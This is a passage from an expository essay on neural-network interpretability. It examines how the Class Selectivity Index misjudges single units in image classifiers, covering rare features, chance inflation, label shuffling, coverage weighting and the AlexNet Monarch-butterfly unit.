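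For groups chosen in advance, Alsallakh and colleagues used a ratio that doesn't rely on means. They divided the activation that three quarters of the group's images exceed by the activation that only a quarter of the other images exceed. A value above 1 requires the neuron to respond more strongly to most of the group's images than to most others, so a few extreme activations can't produce it. By this measure, no neuron in an early layer of GoogLeNet singled out wheeled vehicles, but some neurons in a later layer did.

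Labels can be too coarse as well as too fine. The same researchers found that some ImageNet classes contain distinct kinds of image, such as whole and cut apples or red and other mushrooms, and that these activated different neurons. A unit that responds only to red mushrooms scores 1 under the label "mushroom", and so does a unit that responds to every mushroom.

### Channels that serve two unrelated classes

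The clock-and-cauliflower unit has a real counterpart. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) looked for channels with two unrelated roles in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Their method, which doesn't use the CSI, starts from an estimate of how much each channel contributes to the network's output for a class. At each position, they multiply the channel's activation by the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with that activation), then add up the results over all positions.

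A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution on more than 75% of that class's training images. Channels relevant to two or more classes are candidates for polysemanticity. Many of them will still be monosemantic, since a channel may detect one feature that several dog breeds share.

To sort the candidates, Hesse and colleagues averaged how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed to a candidate's activation for each class. This gives one list of numbers per class. If the lists for two classes are alike, the candidate is probably detecting the same thing in both. If they differ, separate sets of earlier channels are driving it. The researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no overlap, and called a channel polysemantic for a pair of classes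 if the similarity was below 0.5.

Channel 1660 was relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers, two classes with a similarity of 0.47. Its most strongly activating image patches came from both. The similarity is only just below the cut-off of 0.5, and Hesse and colleagues say they picked their thresholds by hand. They did check the cut-off against WordNet, and almost all pairs of classes below it were far apart in the hierarchy, as one would expect if the pairs had little in common visually.

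In a further experiment that strengthens the case, the researchers replaced each polysemantic channel with two new ones, each without the inputs that mattered mainly for the other class, and added a third channel to correct for double counting. They then ran the network on images that had not been used to design the split. On images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original channel's activation and the second averaged −21%. On images of the second class, the figures were −9% and 125%. Two fairly separate mechanisms seem to have been feeding the same channel.

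A perfect split would barely change the CSI of an idealised channel that responds equally to two of a thousand classes, raising it from 0.998 to 1. Channel 1660 may score much lower than this idealised channel, because it may respond weakly to many other classes or strongly to some for which it hardly affects the output. Hesse and colleagues don't report its mean activation for each class.

Hesse and colleagues also don't report how many polysemantic channels they found, although their averages cover all of them. *PURE* (2024) gives a rough idea of the scale from a different test on the same layer of ResNet-50. It groups the images that most activate a neuron by which earlier parts of the network drive the response, then checks whether the images within each group are more alike than the full set. It measures likeness with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Splitting the images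 noticeably increased likeness for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons. One neuron seemed to have three meanings, so two groups weren't enough. These few hundred may not be the channels that Hesse and colleagues would pick, because *PURE*'s test doesn't require a neuron to matter for two different classes.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) also suggest that polysemantic channels are common late in ResNet-50. They divided each channel's 50 most activating patches into two to five clusters and combined three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match class labels, and how clearly each cluster fits a verbal description. Channels in the network's fourth and last stage scored higher than those in the third.

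I would be cautious about that result.

Later layers follow class labels more closely anyway, which could raise the second score even for a channel with a single broad feature, such as one whose patches cluster by dog breed. The first score's test against chance is also weak. Gupta and Kumar compare the clusters with those they find after randomly rotating the data, but rotation preserves all distances between patches, so the rotated data are just as clustered.

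## Features that fire rarely

A unit that detects a rare feature without error can score close to 0 or exactly 1, depending mostly on how active the unit is when the feature is absent.

Suppose a unit has a background activation of *b* on every image, and its activation rises by *a* when its feature is present. The feature appears in a share *p* of the images in one class and in a smaller share *q* of the images in every other class. The class-conditional means are *b* + *pa* for the best class and *b* + *qa* for each of the others, so

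CSI = (*p* − *q*)*a* / [(*p* + *q*)*a* + 2*b*].

The results that follow from this formula are calculations, not measurements on real networks.

### How a background lowers the score

ImageNet has a class for peacocks. Imagine that 1% of its images show a white peacock, that no other class contains any, and that a unit detects them perfectly. Then *q* is 0 and the formula becomes

CSI = *pa* / (*pa* + 2*b*).

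With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, the unit's activation is 10.1 on white peacocks and 0.1 on everything else. Any threshold between those values separates the two groups without error, yet the score is only 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. The score is low because it uses the mean activation over all peacock images, and the few white peacocks raise that mean only from 0.1 to 0.2.

Averaging over positions dilutes the response again. If the feature fills only one position in a 7 × 7 feature map, the image's average rises by 10/49, or about 0.2, instead of 10. The score is then about 0.5 even if every image in the class contains the feature:

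| Share of the class with the feature (p) | Feature fills the map | Feature fills 1 of 49 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The score also depends on the size of the feature map. Ranadive and colleagues averaged over positions in all four modules of ResNet-50, whose maps usually shrink from 56 × 56 positions in the first module to 7 × 7 in the last. With the same activations, a feature that responds at a single position in every image of one class would score 0.02 in the first module, 0.06 in the second, 0.20 in the third and 0.51 in the fourth. The difference disappears if the feature is active over the same share of the map in each module.

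A unit can also have an average background of 0.1 if it is off on 99% of images and reaches 10 on the other 1%, for reasons unrelated to its main feature. Superposition makes this kind of background likely for rare features, because they tend to share units with other features. The white-peacock unit would score 0.33 with either kind of background, although it would be monosemantic if the background were faint and steady, and polysemantic if the background came from occasional strong responses to something else.

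Neuroscientists have found a similar problem with a measure of the share of stimuli that activate a neuron. The measure divides the square of the neuron's mean firing rate by the mean of its squared rates, which gives the correct share if the neuron is either off or firing at one fixed rate. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a study of cells in the medial temporal lobe, shows that a neuron's firing to non-target stimuli can dominate the result, while its response to targets hardly affects it. For example, a neuron that fires at a rate of 10 for one stimulus in 1,000 and at 0.1 for the rest gets a value of 0.11, which is 110 times the true share.

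A rare feature that appears equally often in every class scores 0, with or without a background, because *p* and *q* are equal. For example, a unit that detects lens flare would score 0 if 0.5% of the photographs in each class had lens flare.

The constant ε can also lower the score of a rare feature, because rarity brings the class mean closer to ε. With no background and *a* = 10, an ε of 10⁻⁷ halves the score only if the feature occurs in one image out of 100 million. If the activations are weak, the score halves at a much higher rate of occurrence. In a class of 50 images, a single activation of 0.00025 at one of 49 positions in one image gives a mean of about 10⁻⁷.

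A unit that fires on one of 100,000 tokens naming people, with an activation of 0.05, would score 0 instead of 1 under the stricter cut-off of 10⁻⁶ in Deshpande's variant. Dividing all of a unit's activations by its largest activation before averaging mostly avoids this problem without otherwise changing the score.

How often a feature occurs affects all these scores because the class means come from natural inputs. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) avoids this by presenting each feature alone and at the same strength, then dividing a neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. The method requires a complete list of the features, which researchers have for toy models but not for networks trained on photographs or text.

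### How a silent background raises it

Subtracting the background, as physiologists sometimes do, seems like an easy way to correct the white-peacock unit's low score. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser, 2014) assumes that the experimenter has subtracted each cell's blank-screen activity from its responses. Subtracting 0.1 from each of the unit's activations raises its score from 0.33 to 1.

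Any unit that fires only in one class gets an index of 1, however rarely it fires. When *b* and *q* are both 0, the formula reduces to *pa* / *pa*, which is 1 for every *p* above 0. Among units that fire only on peacocks, one that fires on a single peacock scores the same as one that fires on all of them.

The following scores are for *a* = 10 and *q* = 0:

| Share of the class with the feature (p) | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.001 | b = 0 |
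|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the score rises from 0.05 to 1 as the background falls from 1% of the feature's strength to zero. The score is above 0.5 exactly when *pa* is greater than 2*b*, so the rarer the feature, the more its score depends on a background that may be too faint to notice in a plot. Latents of a sparse autoencoder often have no background.

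A unit can also score high when most of its firings come from outside its best class. With *b* = 0, the formula becomes (*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q*). If a unit fires on 5% of the images in one class and 1% of those in each other class, always with the same strength, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. With 1,000 classes of equal size, only 0.5% of its firings come from the best class. Rates of 0.05% and 0.01% would give the same score, because it depends only on their ratio.

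In general, when classes have equal numbers of images, the best class supplies a share *r* / (*r* + *C* − 1) of a unit's total activation, where *r* is the ratio of the two means and *C* is the number of classes:

| CSI | r | Share from the best of 10 classes | Share from the best of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 5 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 19 | 68% | 1.9% |
| 0.98 | 99 | 92% | 9% |
| 0.998 | 999 | 99% | 50% |

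With 1,000 classes, then, a unit needs a score of 0.998 before its best class supplies even half of its activation.

The index can overstate the selectivity of sparse units. An appendix to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* uses made-up data with ten classes of 100 images to show that a unit can score 1 when only one image activates it. The paper warns that a high score may reflect a small subset of a class, and that this is "especially true when a unit's activation is sparse". Another made-up unit is highly active for every class but slightly more so for one. It scores only 0.06, although all its highest activations come from that class.

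The second example shows that a background can hide a consistent preference, but its feature isn't rare. Morcos et al. and Leavitt and Morcos warn about low scores, but for units with a little information about many classes. The claim that the index understates rare features doesn't seem to appear explicitly in published work, so it rests on the calculations above.

### High scores by chance

Picking the class with the highest mean inflates scores in small samples, and it does so much more for units that fire rarely.

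ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes of 50 images each. A unit that fires on one image in 10,000, regardless of class, should score 0. In a set of this size it fires on about five images, which almost always belong to five different classes. If the activations are equal, those five classes have the same mean and the other 995 have a mean of 0. One of the five is treated as the best class and compared with the average of the other 999, which gives a score of 995 / 1,003, or 0.99.

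The effect shrinks as units fire more often. These are typical scores for units that fire at random with an activation of 1, on the same set of 50,000 images:

| Share of all images that activate the unit | Typical chance score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 |

A layer full of rarely firing units could therefore have a high average score even if none of them had anything to do with the classes.

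Mazurek and colleagues demonstrated the same bias with simulated visual cortex cells. One cell had no preference for any orientation, but they added random noise to ten trials per direction and took the direction with the largest average response as the preferred one. Their index, which divides the difference between the responses to the preferred and perpendicular orientations by the preferred response, was 0.58. Dividing by the sum of the two responses, as the CSI does, would give 0.41. They point out that random variation across stimuli pushes such indices above zero, so a score above zero isn't evidence of selectivity.

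The chance level also depends on how a unit's means are distributed. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (You et al., 2021) applied the CSI formula to networks that estimate distance from a single photograph, with 64 ranges of distance in place of classes. Its baseline is the expected score of a unit whose mean responses are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. With many ranges, the largest mean is close to the maximum and the others average about half of it, so the score is about (1 − ½) / (1 + ½) = 1/3. The units in the paper's two standard networks averaged 0.43 and 0.47 on test images.

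This baseline would be far too low for rare features. A unit that fires on five random images out of 50,000 has a mean activation of 0 for nearly every class, so its chance score is 0.99. The baseline needs to come from units that fire as rarely as the one being tested.

### Choosing the class on one half of the data

One remedy is to choose the best class on half the images and compute the score on the other half. *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons* used this approach to measure orientation tuning. The researchers found each cell's preferred orientation from the even-numbered trials, then compared its responses to that orientation and the perpendicular one on the odd-numbered trials. They split the trials because an ordinary index can be large for sparse activity "even if the cells are untuned".

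For the CSI, the steps are:

1. Divide the images of each class at random into halves A and B.
2. Find the class with the highest mean activation in half A.
3. In half B, compute the mean for that class and the average mean of the other classes.
4. Put these two numbers into the CSI formula, even if the chosen class no longer has the highest mean.

The score can now be negative, which means that the unit prefers its chosen class in half A but not in half B.

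In the orientation study, the expected score for a cell with no preference is 0, because the index compares two orientations and chance is equally likely to favour either. The CSI compares one class with the average of many others, which matters a lot for units that rarely fire. Suppose three of the five random firings fall in half A and two in half B. The chosen class is one of the three that fired in half A, and it almost certainly has no firings in half B. Its mean there is 0 while the average of the other classes is slightly above 0, so the score is −1. Most random units of this kind would score −1, and a few would score close to 1 by luck.

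Even when there is no selectivity, these scores therefore can't be expected to average 0 over a layer. The difference between the two means in half B does have an expected value of 0 in that case, so it is better to average that difference, provided the units' activations are on a common scale.

Splitting the data also makes real rare features harder to detect. If a unit fires on only two images, both from the same 50-image class, there is a 49% chance that both land in the same half. The unit then doesn't fire in the other half and has no usable score. With five such images, the chance falls to 5%, and with ten it is below 0.1%. Repeating the split with different random halves helps, but can't make up for having only two active images.

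You et al. first trained networks to raise the ordinary index on each minibatch. When a batch contained no examples of a unit's preferred range of distances, this training encouraged the unit to respond to something else. Some units stopped responding to any distance. You et al. then assigned each unit a range before training, so that its class did not have to be chosen from the data. For the network with an average index of 0.43, training on the ordinary index raised the average to 0.60 on test images, while assigning the ranges raised it to 0.75.

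### Shuffling the labels

The other remedy is to estimate what the unit would score if the labels were unrelated to its activations. This involves shuffling the labels among the images while keeping the activations fixed, then choosing the best class again and recomputing the CSI. Repeating this 1,000 times or more gives a null distribution, the scores that chance alone would produce for that unit. If only 1% of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real score.

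Choosing the best class again after every shuffle is essential, because keeping the original class would omit the step that inflates the real score.

*Reliable Inference of the Encoding of Task States by Individual Neurons* applied this method to a closely related index. The researchers scored each neuron by taking the difference between its average activity when an animal was in the open arm of a maze and when it was in the closed arm, then dividing by the sum of the two. They then shuffled the neuron's activity 1,000 times and called the neuron selective for the open arm if its real score was above 97.5% of the shuffled scores. They used only neurons with more than ten recorded events, which left 692 neurons from eight animals.

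*The Interaction of Cue Type and Its Associated Behavioral Response* also shuffled its trial labels 1,000 times, but compared the real score only with the average of the shuffled scores. The average shows how large a typical chance score is, but keeping the whole distribution is better because it also shows how often chance produces a score as high as the real one.

Shuffling can distinguish units whose CSI is almost the same. The unit with five firings in five different classes scores 0.992, and so does nearly every shuffled version of it. A unit whose five firings all come from one class scores 1, and fewer than one in a trillion shuffles would put all five in the same class.

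If a unit fires on only one image, every shuffle gives a score of 1, so the test is uninformative. When only one unit is tested, two firings in the same class are fairly strong evidence of selectivity, since a shuffle puts both in the same class only about once in 1,000 times. But among 100,000 latents that each fire on two random images, about 98 would pass this test by chance. Searching a large dictionary for selective latents therefore requires a stricter threshold and enough shuffles to estimate such small probabilities.

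A unit can have a statistically significant score and still be a poor detector. Suppose a unit fires five times, twice on images from one class and once each on images from three others. Its score is 0.997, and only about 1% of shuffles would score as high. Yet the unit misses 48 of the 50 images in its best class, and most of its firings are on images from other classes.

Shuffling and splitting both assume that the examples are independent. Several photographs of the same white peacock, or many tokens from the same document, can make one accidental response look like a repeated one. It is safer to keep such groups together when splitting the data, and to shuffle labels between groups rather than within them.

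A confidence interval alone won't solve the problem. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* computed intervals for a similar index by resampling trials with replacement 10,000 times, and discarded scores with an interval wider than 0.66. That index compares two fixed types of trial, whereas the CSI uses whichever class has the highest mean in each new sample. For the unit with five scattered firings, the CSI's interval would therefore run from about 0.99 to 1, which would make a chance score look precise.

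The same study also excluded scores based on very little total activity. Requiring a minimum number of active images is sensible for the CSI too, and more than ten seems a reasonable starting point. But a feature that occurs once in 10,000 images will usually fail this requirement on a set of 50,000, so keeping such features requires more data.

### Weighting the score by coverage

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, changed the index itself. They multiply it by the unit's coverage of its best class:

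weighted CSI = coverage × CSI.

They added the extra factor because many activations in their networks were zero. Without it, a neuron that fires on very few members of a class could get a high score for that class. They call the weighted version "CSI", so readers can easily mistake their results for ordinary CSI scores.

Barsbey and colleagues studied whether a network relies on the features that define a class or on spurious ones, which predict the label in the training data but not in the test data. In Colored MNIST, the shape of a digit determines its label, but its colour also matches the label in 97.5% of training images. Double MNIST puts a brighter digit beside the one that determines the label, and Corrupted CIFAR-10 combines objects with different kinds of image damage. They also used photographs of faces and birds, as well as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They scored the neurons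 in the layer just before the output, using test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and averaged the scores.

Higher learning rates (larger steps during training) generally went with higher weighted scores, better test accuracy and smaller losses of accuracy when the researchers removed neurons or filters. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, the average score ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across learning rates, and accuracy from 68% to 92%. When the task was to decide whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, the average score never exceeded 0.15, even though accuracy reached 86%.

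A higher weighted score didn't always mean better accuracy. In a separate comparison on Colored MNIST, varying a penalty on large weights produced average scores as high as 0.87, while varying the learning rate produced at most 0.64. But the best accuracy from varying the penalty was slightly lower, at 90% compared with 92%.

To check the weighted average, Barsbey and colleagues used Double MNIST, where the two digits occupy different parts of the image, and estimated how much each pixel contributed to the network's predictions. The relevant digit's share of the contribution followed the same pattern across learning rates as the weighted average. This is good evidence that the weighted average tracks which digit a network uses, but it doesn't validate the scores of individual neurons. The weighted average also can't show whether neurons became more selective or just fired on more examples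 of their best class.

For a single unit, weighting does fix the overstatement. These are the scores of five imaginary units, with 1,000 classes of equal size:

| Unit | CSI | Coverage | Weighted CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every peacock and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fires on 5% of one class and 1% of every other | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Fires on five random images, with 50 images per class | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
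| Fires only on white peacocks, 1% of the class | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same, with a background of 0.1 on every image | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

But the white-peacock unit without a background now ranks below the unit that fires at random. Weighting scores a pure feature of a rare subtype as a poor detector of the whole class. If white peacocks had their own label, the same unit would have full coverage and score 1.

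The last row shows another flaw. A unit with a background activation of 0.1 is active on every image, so its coverage is 1 and the weighting has no effect. Adding a useless background to the white-peacock unit raises its weighted score from 0.01 to 0.33. Counting a unit as active only when its activation is clearly above the background would prevent this, but the score would then depend on the threshold chosen.

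The ordinary CSI and the coverage are more informative when reported separately, along with the number of images that activate the unit. A score of 1 with 1% coverage could come from a pure detector of white peacocks or from a single accidental firing in a class of 100 images. Multiplying the score by the coverage gives 0.01 in both cases, but the count shows whether there are enough active images to investigate further.

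## Checking a high score against single images

A high Class Selectivity Index shows only that one average is much larger than another. The simplest way to check the individual images behind those averages is to plot one dot per image, placed from left to right by activation and coloured by class. Researchers call this a jitterplot because the dots have random heights, which keep them from hiding one another. If the unit detects its best class, that class's dots form a separate group on the right. If they are scattered along the whole axis, the unit misses many images of that class.

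Three numbers summarise such a plot:

- Precision among the top images is the share of the most strongly activating images, often the top 60, that belong to one class.
- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image from outside the class.
- Informedness is recall + specificity − 1 at a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of the class's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it. Researchers usually try every threshold and keep the highest value.

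Suppose a unit's activations are 9, 8, 3 and 0 on four images of peacocks, and 5, 2 and six zeros on eight images from other classes. The means are 5 and 0.875, so the CSI is 0.70. Two of the top three images are peacocks, so precision among those three is 0.67. Two of the four peacock images have higher activations than any non-peacock image, so recall at perfect precision is 0.50. The highest informedness is 0.625, with a threshold just below 3, where recall is 3/4 and specificity is 7/8.

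At that threshold, one of the eight non-peacock images is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 12.5%. But only four images are above the threshold, so 25% of them are not peacocks. The two percentages have different denominators, and they can differ greatly when the class is rare.

### Thousands of units in AlexNet

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* applied these checks to AlexNet, a 2012 network. The team ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They scored 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). AlexNet had been trained on these photographs, and the team excluded the ones it misclassified, so the results probably overstate how selective the units are.

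The precision test comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They showed people the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, and counted the unit as an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same kind of object. The AlexNet team used ImageNet labels instead of human judges. This is stricter for broad features such as dog heads, which ImageNet spreads over many labels.

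An earlier report on the same units, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, gives averages for each layer:

| Average over units | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| CSI for the second-best class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Precision among the top 100 images | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
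| Recall at perfect precision | below 0.0025 | below 0.0025 | below 0.0025 |

In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CSI above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest CSI (0.94) had a precision of 0.11 among its top 100 images. Across all units, CSI had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and 0.14 with the highest informedness. Choosing units by CSI therefore gives a very different selection from choosing them by precision or informedness.

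The second row of the table uses the second-best class instead of the best one. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans. This check takes almost no extra work and would catch many units whose best class is barely ahead of the next.

Recall at perfect precision was low everywhere. The best unit in the hidden layers, fc7.255, had a CSI of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies, but a recall at perfect precision of 0.08. At least one image of something else activated the unit more strongly than 92% of the butterflies did.

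This measure is extremely strict, and a single mislabelled photograph can bring it down to zero. Gale and colleagues also computed it for AlexNet's output units before the softmax, the step that turns outputs into probabilities, and the average was only about 5%. Each of these units stands for one class by design, and the study used only images that AlexNet had classified correctly. One of the best, the goldfinch unit, reached 8.4%, although almost all goldfinches activated it fairly strongly. So a hidden unit with a value of 0.08 may still be a useful detector.

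### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199, the best-documented case, has a CSI of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. It easily counts as a butterfly detector by Zhou and colleagues' standard.

But the data set contains 1,241 correctly classified Monarch butterflies, so those 59 are less than 5% of the total. The rest are spread over the whole range of activations, from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39.2. The unit has an activation of zero on 72 butterfly images, and Gale and colleagues note that this is by far its most common response to the class. The example images they show at zero are easily recognisable as Monarch butterflies.

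A score of 0.92 means that the unit's mean activation on butterfly images is about 24 times its mean on non-butterfly images, which must therefore be about 1.6. The non-butterfly mean is so low mainly because the unit is off on 596,734 images, or about 83% of the total. Among the non-butterfly images that do activate the unit, the mean is roughly 9.8. If you left out every image with an activation of zero, butterflies included, the two means would be about 41.6 and 9.8, and the score would drop to 0.62.

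A good butterfly detector should output zero on images of anything else, so the zeros shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact. But they hide the images from other classes that do activate the unit. About 120,000 such images activate fc6.1199, roughly 100 for every butterfly image that does. Their activations are usually weaker, and averaging them with some 600,000 zeros gives a mean close to zero. The same can happen with other features that rarely fire.

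### Are 99% of its responses false alarms?

In AlexNet, the highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, for another unit that prefers Monarch butterflies, but *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* gives that unit a "false alarm rate" above 99%. The rate is also above 99% for fc6.1199, which has an informedness of 0.82.

The paper's explanation of the 99% figure shows that it is the share of images above the threshold that come from other classes. It can't be the false-alarm rate as the paper defines it, which is the share of images from other classes that lie above the threshold. Informedness equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, so a unit with an informedness of 0.91 can have a false-alarm rate of at most 9%.

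The share of images above the threshold that come from other classes depends heavily on how common the class is. Monarch butterflies make up 0.17% of the images. Suppose fc6.1199 reaches its informedness of 0.82 with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92. About 1,117 butterflies would lie above the threshold, along with about 57,600 (8%) of the other 720,295 images. Around 98% of the images above the threshold would then come from other classes. If half the images in the data set were butterflies, the same recall and specificity would reduce that share to about 8%.

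These are the results for several specificities, with recall fixed at 0.90:

| Specificity | Informedness | Other images above the threshold | Their share of all images above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.82 | 57,624 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 7,203 | 87% |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 720 | 39% |
| 0.9999 | 0.8999 | 72 | 6% |

Even if a unit stays below the threshold for 99 out of 100 other images, most of the images above it would be false alarms. At this recall, specificity has to exceed 99.84% for butterflies to outnumber false alarms. A share of 98% is therefore much weaker evidence against a unit than it sounds.

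The paper's figure of "over 99%" also seems slightly too high. Since 72 butterflies have an activation of zero, recall can't exceed 0.94 at any threshold above zero. Combined with an informedness of 0.82, this caps the share from other classes at about 98.7%. For the unit with an informedness of 0.91, the cap is about 98.1% even with perfect recall. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument.

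The choice of threshold matters more. Informedness weights recall and specificity equally however rare the class is, so the threshold that maximizes it tends to be loose, admitting most butterflies but also tens of thousands of other images. A threshold that admits only the top 60 images gives one false alarm but misses 95% of the butterflies. Lowering it to admit the top 100 gives 95 butterflies, still under 8% of the class.

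The table also shows a weakness of informedness as a measure for rare classes. It rises by only 0.01 between the second row and the last, while the share of false alarms falls from 87% to 6%. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a related problem in vision and language models. They removed half of a concept's labels at random and checked whether each of 18 measures fell. A measure that appears to be informedness on a different scale fell noticeably for only 64% of neurons. If half the butterflies lost their labels, the butterfly unit's recall would stay at about 0.90, but half of the butterflies that activate it, about 560, would now count as false alarms. Because there are 720,000 other images, informedness would fall by less than 0.001.

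Precision among the top images has the opposite weakness, because it ignores everything below the cut-off. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds only to pets gets a perfect score for the description "animal", since all its top images show animals. They call this measure "recall" because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Fixed class labels reduce the problem, but precision still can't show how many members of the class the unit misses.

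The evidence that fc6.1199 prefers butterflies is overwhelming, because a random set of 60 images would most likely contain none. The evidence that it doesn't detect them is also good, since a strict threshold misses nearly all of them and a loose one lets in about 50 other images for each butterfly. The study's suggested criterion is that a unit could reasonably be called a detector if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Neither of the two thresholds described for this unit meets that criterion, though the study gives no figures for the thresholds in between. The team interprets the unit as responding to some unknown feature that is more frequent in Monarch butterflies than in other classes. That feature might be a single, coherent one, such as a particular wing pattern, in which case the unit would be monosemantic but still a poor butterfly detector.

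### What people see in the generated images

The team also tested whether the CSI agrees with human descriptions of what a unit responds to. For each unit, a second network generated 100 realistic images that strongly activated the unit, and the team arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. Volunteers said whether the images in a panel had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. The test used 3,299 panels and 333 volunteers, with five or six volunteers judging each unit.

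| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of those, people's answer matches the class with the highest CSI | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |
| Of those, people's answer matches the class of the most activating image | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |

For the output layer, the answers nearly always matched the class the unit was trained to recognise, so the method works when there is a clear object to find. In the hidden layers, few units had recognisable images, and for most of those the class with the highest CSI was not the one people saw in the images. One conv5 unit produced images that everyone took to be dogs, and a flat-coated retriever activated it most strongly, but its highest-scoring class by CSI was "monitor".

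I wouldn't read much into the 0% for conv5, since it comes from only about 11 units (4.3% of 256). If the true rate of agreement were 18.9%, as in fc6, a sample of 11 would still show no matches about one time in ten.

The instructions also limit what the study can show about monosemanticity. Volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A perfect detector of curves or stripes would therefore count as uninterpretable, although it responds to a single feature. The results show that few hidden units in AlexNet stand for nameable objects, but not how many stand for something simpler.

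### Beyond AlexNet

The AlexNet team ran a smaller check on two networks from 2014, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using units that an earlier method, Network Dissection, had labelled as bus detectors. That method compares the area where a unit's feature map is active with the area that people have marked as a bus. It labels the unit a bus detector if the overlap divided by the combined area is above 0.04.

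The test set had 100 images from each ImageNet class, and three of the classes were buses. None of the 49 units had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, and several had none. The unit with the highest CSI, at 0.82, was in VGG-16. It was active on 99% of the buses and 49% of everything else, and 53 of its top 100 images were buses. Buses make up only 0.3% of the images, so the unit again shows a strong preference for them, but it would make a poor bus detector.

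More recent work suggests that disagreement between measures is a general problem. In a conference abstract, *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first required a unit to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to other images, which corresponds to a CSI of about 0.33 with faces fixed in advance as the class. The second, d-prime, compares the difference between the mean responses to faces and to other images with the spread of responses around those means. The other two were statistical tests of whether responses to faces were higher.

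The ratio of means selected up to 20% of individual units in a layer, while no other measure selected more than 3%. When the researchers combined each feature map's activations over all positions, d-prime selected the most, up to 35% of maps. Sparse firing could explain part of this reversal. A unit that fires with equal strength on 1% of faces and on nothing else has a perfect ratio score, but its d-prime is about 0.14, well below the cut-off of 0.65. Combining positions makes responses less sparse, which should raise d-prime scores.

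Lado and Dobs then ranked feature maps by how much removing them affected the network. The ratio of means correlated most strongly with this ranking, but the correlation was still weak (−0.29). For each measure, they also trained a simple classifier to distinguish 100 people using the activations of 96 maps chosen by that measure. Accuracy was similar for all four measures. This could mean that the maps chosen by each measure are equally useful, or that almost any 96 maps carry enough information about a face.

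Nobody seems to have repeated the full AlexNet comparison on a ResNet or a vision transformer. Zhang and colleagues computed their variant of the index for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained with CLIP, but they reported averages over many units, which don't show how any one unit responds to single images. The combination of high CSI scores and low recall is therefore well established for AlexNet but only partly checked for the other two networks.

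The nearest recent search, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), is on a very different kind of model. It looked for neurons that respond to only one concept in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The tables held records of emergency patients, and the concepts were diagnosis codes. For each code, all 2,304 neurons were ranked by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the code. A neuron gets a high "surprisal" for a code if few other neurons have mutual information as high, and its selectivity is the share of its total surprisal that comes from one code.

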